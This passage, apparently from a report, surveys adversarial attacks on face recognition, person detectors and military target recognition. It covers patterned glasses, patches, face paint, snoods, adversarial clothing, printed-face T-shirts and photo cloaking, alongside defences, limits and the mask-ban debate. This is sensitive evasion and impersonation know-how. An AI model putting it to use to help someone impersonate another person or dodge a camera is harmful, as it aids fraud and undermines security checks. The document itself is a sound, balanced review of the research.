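Evasion worked on 97% to 100% of photographs in five of the six combinations of wearer and network, and on 80% in the sixth. In that case, the wearer's first frames never fooled the smaller network, and he succeeded only with larger ones that covered 10% of the image. He was the only person with glasses in the network's training pictures, and the researchers suspected that it had learned to associate glasses with him.

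The success of impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. Of six attempts, two worked on every photograph, two on 88% and two on only 16%. When the researchers required the network to reach a minimum confidence, as an operator might, the first two attempts still worked every time. The success rates of the two at 88% fell to 75% and 48%, and those of the two at 16% fell to zero.

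Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial online service, by adding coloured frames to digital images; nobody wore the frames. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. The service had to distinguish only ten people, and randomly coloured frames had already made it misidentify several images, so it was not hard to fool in this setup. The researchers did not test whether bystanders would notice the frames, and they acknowledged that a street camera would be harder to fool because the attacker can't control the light or the distance.

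### Tests on people in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have used more people, newer recognisers and less knowledge of the system under attack. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey forehead patch using only the similarity scores from roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries to ArcFace, an openly published recogniser.

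Ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, an older open model that was not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%. The results include both indoor and outdoor recordings, but the paper's discussion of limitations describes only controlled indoor conditions.

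An attack's success rate per frame overstates its chance of evading a system that checks a whole video. If each frame independently had a 66% chance of misidentification, there would be an 87% chance of at least one correct identification in five frames. The true figure would be lower because real frames resemble one another. Even when the system misidentifies the wearer, they may appear lower down the list of candidates that a detective sees.

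In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial face recognition camera as a black box. They designed patterns using three open models, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, and displayed them on a smartphone that volunteers held near their mouths. Each of the five volunteers tried five personal patterns five times. The camera failed to give the right identity in 56% of trials with smoothed patterns and 48% with unsmoothed ones. These results suggest the opposite of the paper's claim that leaving out the smoothing helps patterns transfer to unknown systems.

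Three older attack methods succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials. A black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not stop the camera from recognising the volunteers, so covering the mouth alone can't explain the result. The tests used an access-control setting, with the volunteers close to the camera. The researchers did not name the camera or test its maker's defences.

The most informative of these studies is Borsukiewicz and colleagues' work on painted faces, which the Luxembourg Army funded. They used gradients from open models to choose the colour, width and angle of stripes and chevrons, then looked for patterns that also worked on other models. Painters applied a random pattern and two optimised ones to 20 people. The team took 1,120 high-quality photographs in consistent light, in five poses and at two distances, and ran them through ten open recognisers. The table shows how accurately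 each one recognised photographs of the same person.

| Recogniser | No paint | Random pattern | Most effective pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2 training data) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet (CASIA training data) | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 (SFace synthetic faces) | 98.9% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| IResNet50 (IDiff-Face synthetic faces) | 98.6% | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| IResNet50 (real faces) | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
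| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| SwinFace | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Mean | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

Optimisation clearly helped, since the best pattern lowered the mean by 19 points and random paint lowered it by less than five. But half of the recognisers stayed above 90%, including TransFace, the model on which the researchers had optimised the best pattern. Even white-box access to TransFace therefore did not produce a strong attack on real faces.

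Simulation overstated the paint's effect. When an image generator added the same pattern to photographs, mean accuracy fell to 26%, compared with 80% on painted people. The simulation ranked the patterns in the same order as the real paint, so it can help an attacker choose between designs but can't predict how well one will work. The photographs of painted people were also easy for the recognisers, and the paint lowered similarity scores, but often not below the threshold. A blurred face or a stricter threshold might have caused more failures to match.

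Several participants said that they could not unlock their phones while painted. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a strict threshold because letting in a stranger would be a serious error. Nobody counted the attempts or tested the phones with random paint, so these reports are anecdotal.

Attackers can also use light. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that projected patterns onto faces, using a pool of 50 subjects and testing two open systems and one commercial one. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) use a sheet of glass to reflect another person's face towards the camera, which records a blend of the two faces, much like a morph. Their method uses no optimised pattern.

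The researchers tested 100 identities on five open recognisers and reported high match rates on all five. The attackers' faces were pictures on a laptop screen. The researchers expect the same result with living people but did not test it. They also set the recognisers to falsely match 1% or 5% of strangers. These settings are too loose for a watchlist camera, because even a list of 500 people would produce several false alarms for every passer-by.

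### Why success on one model may not carry over

Transfer happens because networks that learn the same task from similar photographs rely on some of the same features. Suppose a second recogniser's weights are the same size as those in the first example, but have the same sign at only 60% of the pixels. The attacker's changes then push its template entry the intended way at 6,000 pixels and the wrong way at 4,000. The net movement is 2,000 × 0.0003 = 0.6, which is one fifth of the movement in the original model but still 20 times what random changes would typically produce. If the signs matched at only 50% of the pixels, the net movement would be zero.

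Attackers can improve their chances by optimising one pattern against several open models, hoping it will exploit features the models share. Leonenkova and colleagues did this with three models, and the results still varied widely. With their smoothed patterns, the average similarity between a person's plain and altered pictures was 0.15 on the open model MobileFaceNet, but 0.755 on Face++. Scores from different developers aren't directly comparable, and the paper gives no match thresholds for either system. However, average similarity on Face++ was 0.78 to 0.80 with the older methods, so the new one improved on them only slightly there.

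Results on FaceNet overstate how easily attacks transfer. Kaznacheev and colleagues also pasted an unoptimised patch of a stranger's forehead onto digital photographs. It defeated FaceNet in 68% of cases and ArcFace in 6%. FaceNet's near-total failure on their videos may therefore be due as much to its sensitivity to any altered forehead as to the design of the adversarial patch. The two FaceNet models were also the weakest on painted faces.

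Making a pattern look natural can also make it transfer less well to other models. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), a patch reduced a white-box system's retrieval score from 90% to 0.4%, and a natural-looking version reduced it to 5%. The natural-looking patch worked much less well on unfamiliar models because the limits on its appearance left less room for features that transfer.

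Besides its own network, a deployed product has its own software for finding and aligning faces, its own threshold, and perhaps a check for fakes or a rule for combining several frames. Any of these can defeat a pattern that works on the network alone. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers published since 2016. It cites 26 that tested physical attacks in laboratory setups and only four that tested complete systems in uncontrolled conditions, such as phone unlocking. It lists transferring attacks to confidential commercial systems as a continuing challenge.

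Some attacks have reportedly worked against products. *Face De-Identification* (2026), another survey, describes SASMask, a method for designing patterned face masks, as effective for impersonation on commercial platforms. Borsukiewicz and colleagues mention 3D-printed face coverings that got past both recognisers and defences against fakes, though these coverings need special printing and a precise fit. The unnamed camera that failed in about half of Leonenkova and colleagues' trials shows that a product can be vulnerable, but not what proportion of products are. A vendor cannot claim that its product is safe just because nobody has published an attack on it.

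### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training adds attacked images, labelled with the correct identities, to the network's training data. At each step, the developer searches for the pattern that most disrupts the current network, then adjusts the network to resist it. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, note that this slows training and leaves the network open to kinds of attack it did not train on. If each search takes ten gradient calculations, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary faces.

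Input transformation changes an image before it reaches the recogniser. Blurring or compressing the image can remove faint noise. In purification, a generative model redraws the face to remove the attacker's changes. These methods work better against digital attacks than physical ones, because a blur that removes noise will leave a broad painted stripe in place. They can also erase details that the recogniser needs, especially in a small face from a distant camera. Kilany and Mahfouz describe purifying only the images that look suspicious, to avoid rejecting too many honest users.

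Transforming images is not a reliable defence even against digital attacks. According to The Debrief's *New DARPA-Funded AI Tool Can Defeat Modern Facial Recognition Systems*, a program called DiffProtect makes small, realistic changes to expression, eye shape or lighting instead of adding noise. Its altered photographs still fooled recognisers after compression, purification and feature squeezing, which reduces image detail. DiffProtect edits image files, so this doesn't show that a person could wear such changes in front of a camera.

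A separate detector can flag images with suspected adversarial patterns for human review. As with detectors for masks and morphs, most of its alarms will probably be false. A detector trained on spectacle frames may miss forehead patches, and an adaptive attacker can design a pattern that fools both the detector and the recogniser.

An ensemble compares each face using several recognisers. Suppose a pattern evades each of three recognisers half the time, and the system raises an alert if any of them finds a match. If their errors are independent, the pattern evades all three only 12.5% of the time. If they all fail on the same pictures, it still evades all three 50% of the time, so three similar networks add little protection.

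The extra protection against evasion also brings more false alarms. A casino that expected five a day from one recogniser could get up to 15 from three. An operator more worried about impersonation could require all three to agree, but would reject more genuine matches. Either way, the system needs about three times as much computing. Attackers can respond by optimising against several models at once. *CAPAA* (2025) does this against object-recognition software, combining gradients from several classifiers because projected patterns tuned to one often fail on others.

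Replacing an old recogniser may be cheaper than any of these defences. Recognisers differed by almost 50 percentage points on painted faces. Larger or newer recognisers are not reliably better, though, so an operator would have to test the candidates. For example, the small IResNet18 did better than the larger IResNet50 trained on the same data.

### Is this a threat outside the laboratory?

The case for taking these attacks seriously has strengthened since 2016. Researchers have fooled face recognition systems while the people being recognised were moving, and have made a commercial camera fail without knowing how it worked. The materials they used were paint, paper and a phone. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that physical attacks threaten deployed systems more than digital ones do, because anyone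 can present something to a camera.

But the tests on people were small and took place in favourable conditions. None of the three studies of patches, phone screens and paint tested a disguised person on a working police watchlist system. All three studied evasion, so they provide little evidence about whether someone could wear a pattern to pass as a chosen person at a guarded gate. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *ProjAttacker* that earlier physical attacks often struggled to impersonate several targets and failed liveness checks.

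Another obstacle is that people may notice the disguise. Kaznacheev and colleagues admit that people would probably notice their forehead patch, and a phone held over the mouth or a face covered in chevrons is no less conspicuous. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face would usually be a simpler and more effective way to hide a person. An optimised pattern is more useful where guards or laws forbid face coverings but allow paint or unusual glasses.

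The evidence suggests that adversarial patterns can help someone avoid recognition, though unreliably, and that their use to impersonate someone in front of a deployed camera is largely unproven. The risk is greater from an attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, who can rehearse with the same product and so doesn't have to rely on a pattern developed on one system working on another.

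## Avoiding recognition in public places and photo databases

Someone who wants to cross a city without leaving a record of it can interfere with any of four steps in video surveillance. A person detector draws a box round each human figure, and a face detector finds the faces. A recogniser compares each face with stored ones. A tracker links the boxes across frames, and sometimes across cameras, into a record of where each person went. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey of attempts to fool these systems, also treats detection, identification and tracking as separate tasks.

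People tend to describe all four as fooling face recognition, but a method that defeats one step can leave the others working. For example, many systems search the whole picture for faces without first looking for bodies, so a shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector may not affect them.

| | Mask or scarf | Make-up | Patterned clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Little effect | No effect | Can hide the wearer if someone optimised the pattern against a detector |
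| Face detector | Hides some faces, mostly from older software | Occasional effect | Leaves the real face visible |
| Match with a stored face | Often prevents it | Sometimes prevents it | No effect |
| Track | Little effect | Little effect | Breaks the track if the detector loses the wearer, but a striking pattern may make them easier to follow |

The tracking row is an inference from how trackers work, since few researchers have measured it.

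### Masks, scarves and make-up

The Covid-19 pandemic made it urgent to know how well software recognises a half-covered face. In July 2020, Biometric Update reported that NIST had drawn digital masks onto photographs and tested 89 older algorithms on them. Even the best algorithms had error rates between 5% and 50%.

Four months later, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, added 65 newer algorithms. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the best ones failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked faces and about 5% of faces in the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face. Others that did well on unmasked faces failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones. For the median new algorithm, a mask worn below the nose raised the miss rate about sixfold, and one that reached nearly to the eyes raised it about thirtyfold.

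An algorithm can handle a mask by detecting it and then comparing only the area around the eyes with the same area of the stored photograph, which excludes the mask but leaves less information to compare. When both photographs showed masks, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold, presumably because similarity between the masks was counted as similarity between the faces.

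These figures are six years old and come from one-to-one comparisons of travellers who were mostly looking at the camera. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) tested disguises in conditions closer to surveillance. The researchers asked product designers how they would avoid recognition, without telling them how the software works. The designers produced 120 ideas. The researchers tried 50 on themselves, found 19 that worked, and developed seven disguises, which 39 volunteers wore while walking towards a camera at a mock access gate.

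The researchers filmed everyone once and ran the same videos through open-source software from two periods. The table shows how often the software correctly identified the 22 white volunteers. The first two columns give the best result from any configuration, and the last two show how one newer system performed as the database grew. The snood was a thin, printed tube of fabric pulled up over the face.

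| Disguise | Best in 2023 | Best in 2024 | One 2024 system, 39 stored people | Same system, 3,000 more people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Safety goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Hat that lights the face | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |

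Newer software regained most of the performance that the older software had lost to the snoods, partly because it detected more faces. The 2023 configuration that did best on the snood with blobs found only six faces in all the white volunteers' videos, while its 2024 counterpart found 351. The newer software's remaining errors were mostly in identifying the faces it had detected.

The larger database then removed much of the gain. A few visible features may be enough to pick one person out of 39 but not out of 3,000. Petrelli and colleagues explain a similar pattern in their own results this way. A police watchlist or a national photo collection is larger still. But good commercial software would probably do better than the software tested. The researchers used no commercial products because they had promised to keep the volunteers' videos on their own machines.

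The groups were also small. Petrelli and colleagues write that the illuminated hat made Black volunteers easier to recognise, but the best 2023 recognition rate for that group was lower with the light on (75%) than with it off (88%). That is a difference of one person in a group of eight.

Most of the make-up in the early trials failed, possibly because make-up tends to emphasise facial features, but one geometric design worked. The face paint that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested lowered similarity scores, but not always by enough to prevent a match.

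A disguise can also direct suspicion at an uninvolved person who happens to be in the database. One volunteer, a bearded Indian man, was the wrong match 55 times in videos of undisguised white volunteers and about 950 times in videos of them disguised. There were ten times as many disguised videos, so the rate per video did not quite double.

### Clothing that hides its wearer from a person detector

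Patterned clothing can hide people from surveillance AI by disrupting the step that detects them. In 2020, researchers printed an optimised pattern on a T-shirt that hid its wearers from YOLOv2, a common detector, 57% of the time. More recent designs cover more of the body. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports success rates above 90% at most viewing angles in a full circle around the wearer. Ordinary camouflage, which is designed to fool human eyes, had almost no effect.

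Heat-sensing cameras don't detect printed colours, so clothing has to change the wearer's apparent temperature to hide them. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), optimised clothing hid volunteers from a person detector more than 78% of the time at distances of 3 to 8 metres. Beyond 8 metres the effect faded quickly, because the pattern became too small in the picture to influence the detector. The detector reliably detected people in ordinary clothes or in clothes with a random pattern.

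The researchers counted a person as found only if the detector's confidence reached 0.7. A lower threshold would probably find some of the hidden volunteers and produce more false detections elsewhere. An operator with both a visible and a thermal camera can also check any spot where only one of them shows a person.

Shops now sell clothing that supposedly defeats face recognition. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) worries that this clothing is "mostly security theater". He quotes a maker who claims that its patterns confuse algorithms and make wearers much harder to identify. He also quotes a critic named Bell, who replies that none of these products is "tried and tested". Schneier adds that even a tested garment could stop working when the software changes.

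The snoods support his second point well, since they lost most of their effect on a small database within about a year. His first point is harder to settle because the researchers above were testing their own designs. *AdvTiles* did test a rival design, AdvCaT, and found that its performance varied widely with the viewing angle. This is a mild reason to doubt designers' own figures, although competitors also have reasons to find fault. These studies compared research designs with ordinary clothes, so they provide no evidence that clothes sold to defeat surveillance work. They also tested the designs against person detectors, so a customer who wants to avoid a face match needs something else.

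Bell also defends the clothes as a visible sign of resistance, which they can be without fooling any software. But people who wear them to a demonstration because they expect to stay anonymous are in danger.

A serious independent test would have to cover a good deal. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a survey, set out five stages:

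1. digital tests on a single model
2. short-range tests of a real garment in a laboratory
3. tests at other distances and with other cameras
4. tests of whether the effect lasts while a tracker follows the wearer
5. tests with visible and thermal cameras together

Most papers cover the early stages, and far fewer cover all five.

### Faces printed on T-shirts

A face printed on a shirt gives the software an extra face to find rather than hiding the wearer. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues at Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences studied such shirts as a way to impersonate someone at an unattended gate (*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, 2026). The attacker wears the victim's face on a T-shirt under a jacket, opens the jacket in front of the camera and covers their own face.

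Eight people wore 100 different shirts printed with faces in eight poses, which gave 1,608 attack images. Three open-source face detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time on average. In the ordinary pose, they also found the wearer's real face every time, so the shirt did not conceal its wearer. Covering the real face with the hands reduced its detection to about 8%, while a medical mask reduced it only to 97%.

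Once the software had picked the printed face, a match was very likely. In the team's earlier study, *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), two recognisers accepted about 99% of attacks when the attacker had printed the same photograph that the system held for comparison. The study also tested two existing ways of detecting fakes and three new ones. A combination of two of the new methods worked best, but it still missed about one in eight attacks and rejected about one in eight genuine users when set to make both errors at the same rate.

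The new countermeasure measures the gap between the top of the person and the top of the lowest face in the picture, as a share of the image. A real face might begin 0.03 below the top of the head and a printed one 0.45 below, so a limit between 0.3 and 0.4 separates them. The check works even when the attacker hides their real face, because the person detector still finds the body.

The method made no errors on the Darmstadt images, but the 152 genuine pictures came from only 19 people, each standing alone in front of a plain white wall. Even if the pictures were independent, a method with a 2% false alarm rate would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them. On a street, the lowest face in the picture may belong to a child standing next to an adult, and the rule as written would raise an alarm, so the system would first have to match each face to its own body. Ibsen and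 colleagues also note that an attacker might hold the printed fabric in front of their real face. The printed face would then be in the right position, and the system would need its ordinary checks for fakes.

### Why many frames favour the camera

A still photograph gives the software one chance to recognise someone, and a video gives it many. Let *e* be the chance that the person escapes recognition in one frame. If the frames are independent, the chance of escaping in all *n* of them is

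*e*ⁿ

A camera that analyses ten frames a second and has someone in view for two seconds gets 20 chances to recognise them. A disguise that works in 90% of frames would get its wearer past the camera only about one time in eight, because the chance of it working in all 20 frames is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

| Chance of escape in one frame | 5 frames | 20 frames | 50 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
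| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | practically 0% |

Dela Cruz and colleagues make the same objection to much of the research on fooling surveillance. They argue that a pattern that hides someone in a single frame may achieve little if the system identifies them a moment later.

But neighbouring frames are not independent, because they show the same face, in the same disguise and nearly the same light, a tenth of a second apart. A disguise will therefore often have the same effect on the software in one frame as in the next, whether it works or fails.

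For example, if 100 people wear the same disguise, it might fool the software in 99% of frames for 80 of them and in 54% for the other 20, an average of 90%. Over 20 frames, about 82% of the first group and almost none of the second would escape recognition, so about 65 people would get past the camera. The formula with *e* = 0.9 gives 12.

Some evidence suggests that real failures persist in this way. Petrelli and colleagues found one white volunteer eight times harder to identify than another, even though he had paused in front of the camera for several seconds. They also tried analysing five and then ten frames a second instead of two, with no significant change in accuracy. Their system chose whichever name came up most often in a video, so extra frames could have hurt some results while helping others, but the simplest explanation is that the extra frames contained little new information.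 Ngan and colleagues noted that a second attempt at a gate helps a masked person if the first failed because of a bad pose, but may not help if the algorithm consistently fails on that mask.

Some designers now aim to make clothing that evades detection over a whole sequence of frames, as in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025). If such designs succeed, multiplying their per-frame evasion rates will greatly understate how well they work.

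Checking 20 video frames instead of one also gives the software up to 20 times as many chances to mistake a bystander for someone on the watchlist. An operator may therefore require several matching frames before sending an alert, which reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a disguised person to avoid detection. If the software has a 10% chance of recognizing that person in each of 20 independent frames, the person avoids an alert 68% of the time when the rule requires three matches, compared with 12% when one match is enough.

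Filming a person on a long walk past several cameras helps the operator of a face recognition system more than filming them for a long time with one camera, because the angle, light and distance all change. The person may also have to lower a scarf to eat or show a ticket.

### Tracks, distance and other ways to identify a body

If software has tracked a person through a station, a single good view of their face when their scarf comes down can identify them in every earlier and later frame, including those in which the face was covered.

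The track itself can fail, because the software has to link the person correctly at every crossing between cameras, whereas recognition has to work only once. If each link is correct 90% of the time, a track across six cameras has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of staying intact. The software can also switch the track to the wrong person, which is worse because it then records a stranger's movements under the original person's name. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that researchers should test for such identity switches, and note that researchers have studied attacks on trackers less than attacks on detectors.

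Trackers use clothing, build and position as well as faces. Ngan and colleagues mention a suggestion that someone who always wears the same patterned mask would be easier to identify, although they did not want to encourage developers to use it. Similarly, a conspicuous anti-surveillance jacket may confuse a detector at 5 metres but also make the wearer easy for a human operator to describe over the radio.

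At long range, the atmosphere and weather add to the usual problems of pose, lighting and blur, according to *GaitFace* (2026), a collection of face and walking videos for testing long-range recognition. The US intelligence programme BRIAR nevertheless aims to recognise people from 300 metres or more, and from towers and drones that look down at more than 20 degrees. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) calls this very hard, even for human viewers.

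*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) combines the face with body shape and gait, and includes a test that restricts the face to measure what the other two can contribute. Covering the face therefore doesn't guarantee anonymity. But to identify someone by their gait, the operator needs an earlier recording of that person walking, and police forces hold far more photographs of faces than recordings of gaits. For now, body shape and gait are probably more useful for following someone than for identifying them.

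### Cloaking photographs before they reach a database

Another approach is to alter the stored picture rather than interfere with the street camera. Companies have built large face databases by collecting photographs from the web, often without asking. In *Fawkes* (2020), Shawn Shan, Emily Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago described a program that makes small changes to people's photographs before they post them. People hardly notice the changes, but they move the face template towards somebody else's. The program chooses them by the same kind of optimisation used to make adversarial patterns.

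The street camera then records an unaltered face. If its template is (2, 1, 2) and the template from the cloaked photographs is (1, 2, −2), their cosine similarity is 0 and the search returns no match. Shan and colleagues reported protection rates above 95%, and above 80% when the database also contained some unaltered pictures. They also reported complete success in experiments with the commercial services available at the time.

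Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues answered in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that the owner of a face database has an advantage over users who alter, or cloak, their photographs. Users cannot improve the cloak on a photograph after someone has copied it, but the database owner can change the recogniser as often as they like. The cloak therefore fails if any future model can defeat it.

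They described two ways this could happen. The owner can download the public cloaking program, cloak a large set of faces and train a recogniser to identify them correctly. Or the owner can wait for a better recogniser. Since templates from different algorithms can't be compared, an organisation that changes algorithms normally has to reprocess its stored photographs. If the new model turns the cloaked picture into (2, 1, 1.5) and the street picture into (2, 1, 2), their similarity is 0.99, and the organisation can now use the old photographs to identify the person in the street.

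The snood tests show the same asymmetry in video. In 2024, newer software recognised many more of the volunteers than software had in 2023, using the same footage. A disguise that works today may therefore fail later if the operator keeps the footage long enough to search it with better software.

Cloaking can still be useful because some information matters only for a while. A cloak that fails in three years may protect someone from an employer or a stalker until then, and it may be enough against an operator who never upgrades. It is less useful for people with a powerful and patient opponent, who need protection most. Cloaking also does nothing about photographs that other people took, such as a friend's party pictures, and a police force can build its watchlist from custody photographs that the subject had no chance to alter.

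### Who may hide, and from whom

A scarf works equally well for a fugitive bank robber, a dissident the government wants to arrest over an article, and a protester nobody is looking for. Better disguise detection will not distinguish them, because they differ in whether and why anyone is looking for them. Most people would accept that someone wanted on a valid warrant for a violent crime has no right to hide from it, but few would say the same of the dissident, even if that warrant is valid under local law.

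Mask bans deal with this by setting rules for places and events instead of motives. In England and Wales, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets police officers require people to remove disguises within an area and period authorised by a senior officer. Hong Kong's regulation of October 2019 went much further and banned face coverings even at lawful demonstrations, with defences for health, religion and work.

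The best case for banning masks at demonstrations starts with victims of violence, who have no redress if nobody can identify their attackers. A masked crowd can also frighten others off the street without breaking any other law. People who know they can be identified may behave better, and a power to have masks removed lets the police act before anyone is hurt. On this view, peaceful protesters lose little by showing their faces, as protesters usually have.

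The best argument against a ban on face coverings at demonstrations is that people who show their faces can now be identified by others who were not there. A camera can record the whole crowd, and the police, a later government or a private company can search the footage years later with software that did not exist at the time. People with something to lose, such as immigrants, civil servants or those with relatives in an authoritarian country, may stay at home. Exceptions for illness and religion help less than they appear to, because the wearer has to explain their reason to an officer on the spot.

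If face recognition software can identify more people in masks, masks protect protesters less than they hope, and the police have less need of a mask ban to identify suspects afterwards. The main question is then who may search the footage. If a court must approve each search and the police delete the rest of the footage within weeks, a peaceful protester loses fairly little privacy by showing their face. But if anyone in the force can search the footage indefinitely, a mask ban in effect requires protesters to identify themselves. A legislature that wants the stricter rules should pass them before the ban, because otherwise the police will already have footage of uncovered protesters when the rules take effect.

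Police officers cover their faces too. In *Masking protest*, the former UK Biometrics Commissioner Fraser Sampson (2026) treats masks and AI surveillance as a matter of accountability as well as identity. California passed a law in 2025 restricting face coverings for local and federal officers, and the US government sued to stop it. Officers have a real argument for covering their faces, since anyone with a phone can now photograph an officer, search for the face online and perhaps find the officer's family. The argument is even stronger for officers who work undercover.

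But officers can detain people and use force, which protesters cannot lawfully do, so the public has a stronger claim to know who officers are. People also cannot tell whether a masked man without identification is an officer. A large individual number on the uniform would meet much of the need on both sides, because a court could trace it to the officer but someone running a face search could not. This works only if officers display the number and their agency discloses the name when someone complains.

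## Military target recognition and battlefield deception

Armies use software to search footage from drones, aircraft and satellites for vehicles, weapons and people. The software draws a box around each possible target, gives the box a label and a confidence score, and reports the boxes that score above a threshold.

An enemy can deceive target recognition software by concealing real targets so that it misses them, or by using decoys that it reports as real targets. Decoys take up the time of the operator's staff and, if nobody recognizes them as fake, use up weapons. Both methods can work even if the enemy knows nothing about machine learning.

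| | Optimised against a model | Made without reference to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | A printed patch whose colours come from a detector's gradients | Tyres on a bomber's wings, stripes on a truck |
| Decoy | A pattern calculated to make a detector report a tank on bare ground | A wooden radar, a mannequin beside a dummy machine gun |

An optimised pattern exploits a particular model's weights, so its designer needs that model or a similar one. Cruder methods, such as paint and dummies, exploit the training data, because a detector that learns from labelled pictures may miss a truck that looks unlike the trucks in them, or mistake a dummy for a real truck if it looks similar enough. Someone painting a truck only has to guess what the enemy's training pictures show, but can't easily check the guess.

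Using concealment and decoys together makes it harder for the operator to set the detection threshold. In an invented example, an army has 10 disguised trucks and 30 dummies. The software flags 2 trucks and 6 dummies at a strict threshold, and 8 trucks and 24 dummies at a looser one. If analysts can check only 12 alerts a day and pick them at random, they find 2 trucks at the strict threshold and an average of 3 a day at the looser one, out of the 8 flagged.

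### RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep

In the 2022 RAND study, Zhang and colleagues tested only concealment. In their scenario, US forces look for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. Software searches all three, and people review only what it flags. The enemy in this scenario has to alter the object itself, because an enemy with access to the US network could do more damage in other ways than by changing pixels.

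To find out how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge, the researchers began with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures of ten kinds of object, such as ships and dogs. They trained a small network that named 73% of the pictures correctly, then attacked it by altering every pixel slightly, using gradients from either the network itself or a substitute they had trained.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
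|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten kinds of object would score 10%, so even the attacker who knew least made the network almost useless. Zhang and colleagues advise the US military to protect its training data and model weights, but by these figures complete secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. They suggest secrecy may have helped so little because the pictures are so alike that any substitute network an attacker trains closely resembles the original. Blurring the attacker's training pictures, to imitate a different camera, preserved only two more points.

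One defence split the training data three ways, trained a model on each part and kept two models in reserve in case someone stole the first. Each model learned from less data, and accuracy under a black-box attack fell from 18% to between 10% and 12%. Shuffling the pixels before recognition weakened the attacks but lowered ordinary accuracy by 20%.

An attacker on the ground cannot adjust every pixel in a drone's image of a truck, so the researchers next printed patches, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone as it drove through high desert and dense foliage. They had full knowledge of the three detectors. When they added the patches digitally to the detectors' training images, detection fell to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patches could make a detector identify it as two objects, but the effect disappeared once the drone climbed above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the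 camera could no longer record the pattern clearly.

The detectors were at a disadvantage even without patches. None had a category for Jeeps, two were trained on satellite images of towns, and one of those two often labeled the Jeep as a building. The researchers therefore looked mainly at whether each detector located the vehicle, regardless of the label it assigned.

In the radar simulation, placing reflectors on the vehicles cut the model's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining restored it to 56%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. An analyst can find the bright spots without AI, so the reflectors might draw attention to the vehicles they were meant to hide. The team did not test reflectors large enough to obscure the whole scene.

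Plain static and a lower sampling rate worked better than optimised noise against software that recognises voices in intercepted calls. The software correctly identified Mandarin speakers 82% of the time on average. Optimised noise too faint for a listener to notice reduced this to 70%, plain static to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair to the optimised noise, which its inventors designed to corrupt transcripts rather than disguise speakers. However, the optimised noise also stopped working when researchers played it aloud and sent it over the radio.

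Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks optimised to hide objects are less dangerous to the US military than academic research suggests, because cheaper and more practical methods are usually available. They recommended combining several sensors, since a printed patch does not affect radar. Simple majority voting is a poor way to combine them, because two deceived sensors outvote the one that is right. They cited the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when two of its three kinds of sensor failed to recognise her.

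The conclusion is based on a handful of models and one vehicle. The study left decoys for later work and did not cover images altered after they were taken. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has since set up a programme called SABER to attack battlefield AI under more realistic conditions.

### Drones that fly close

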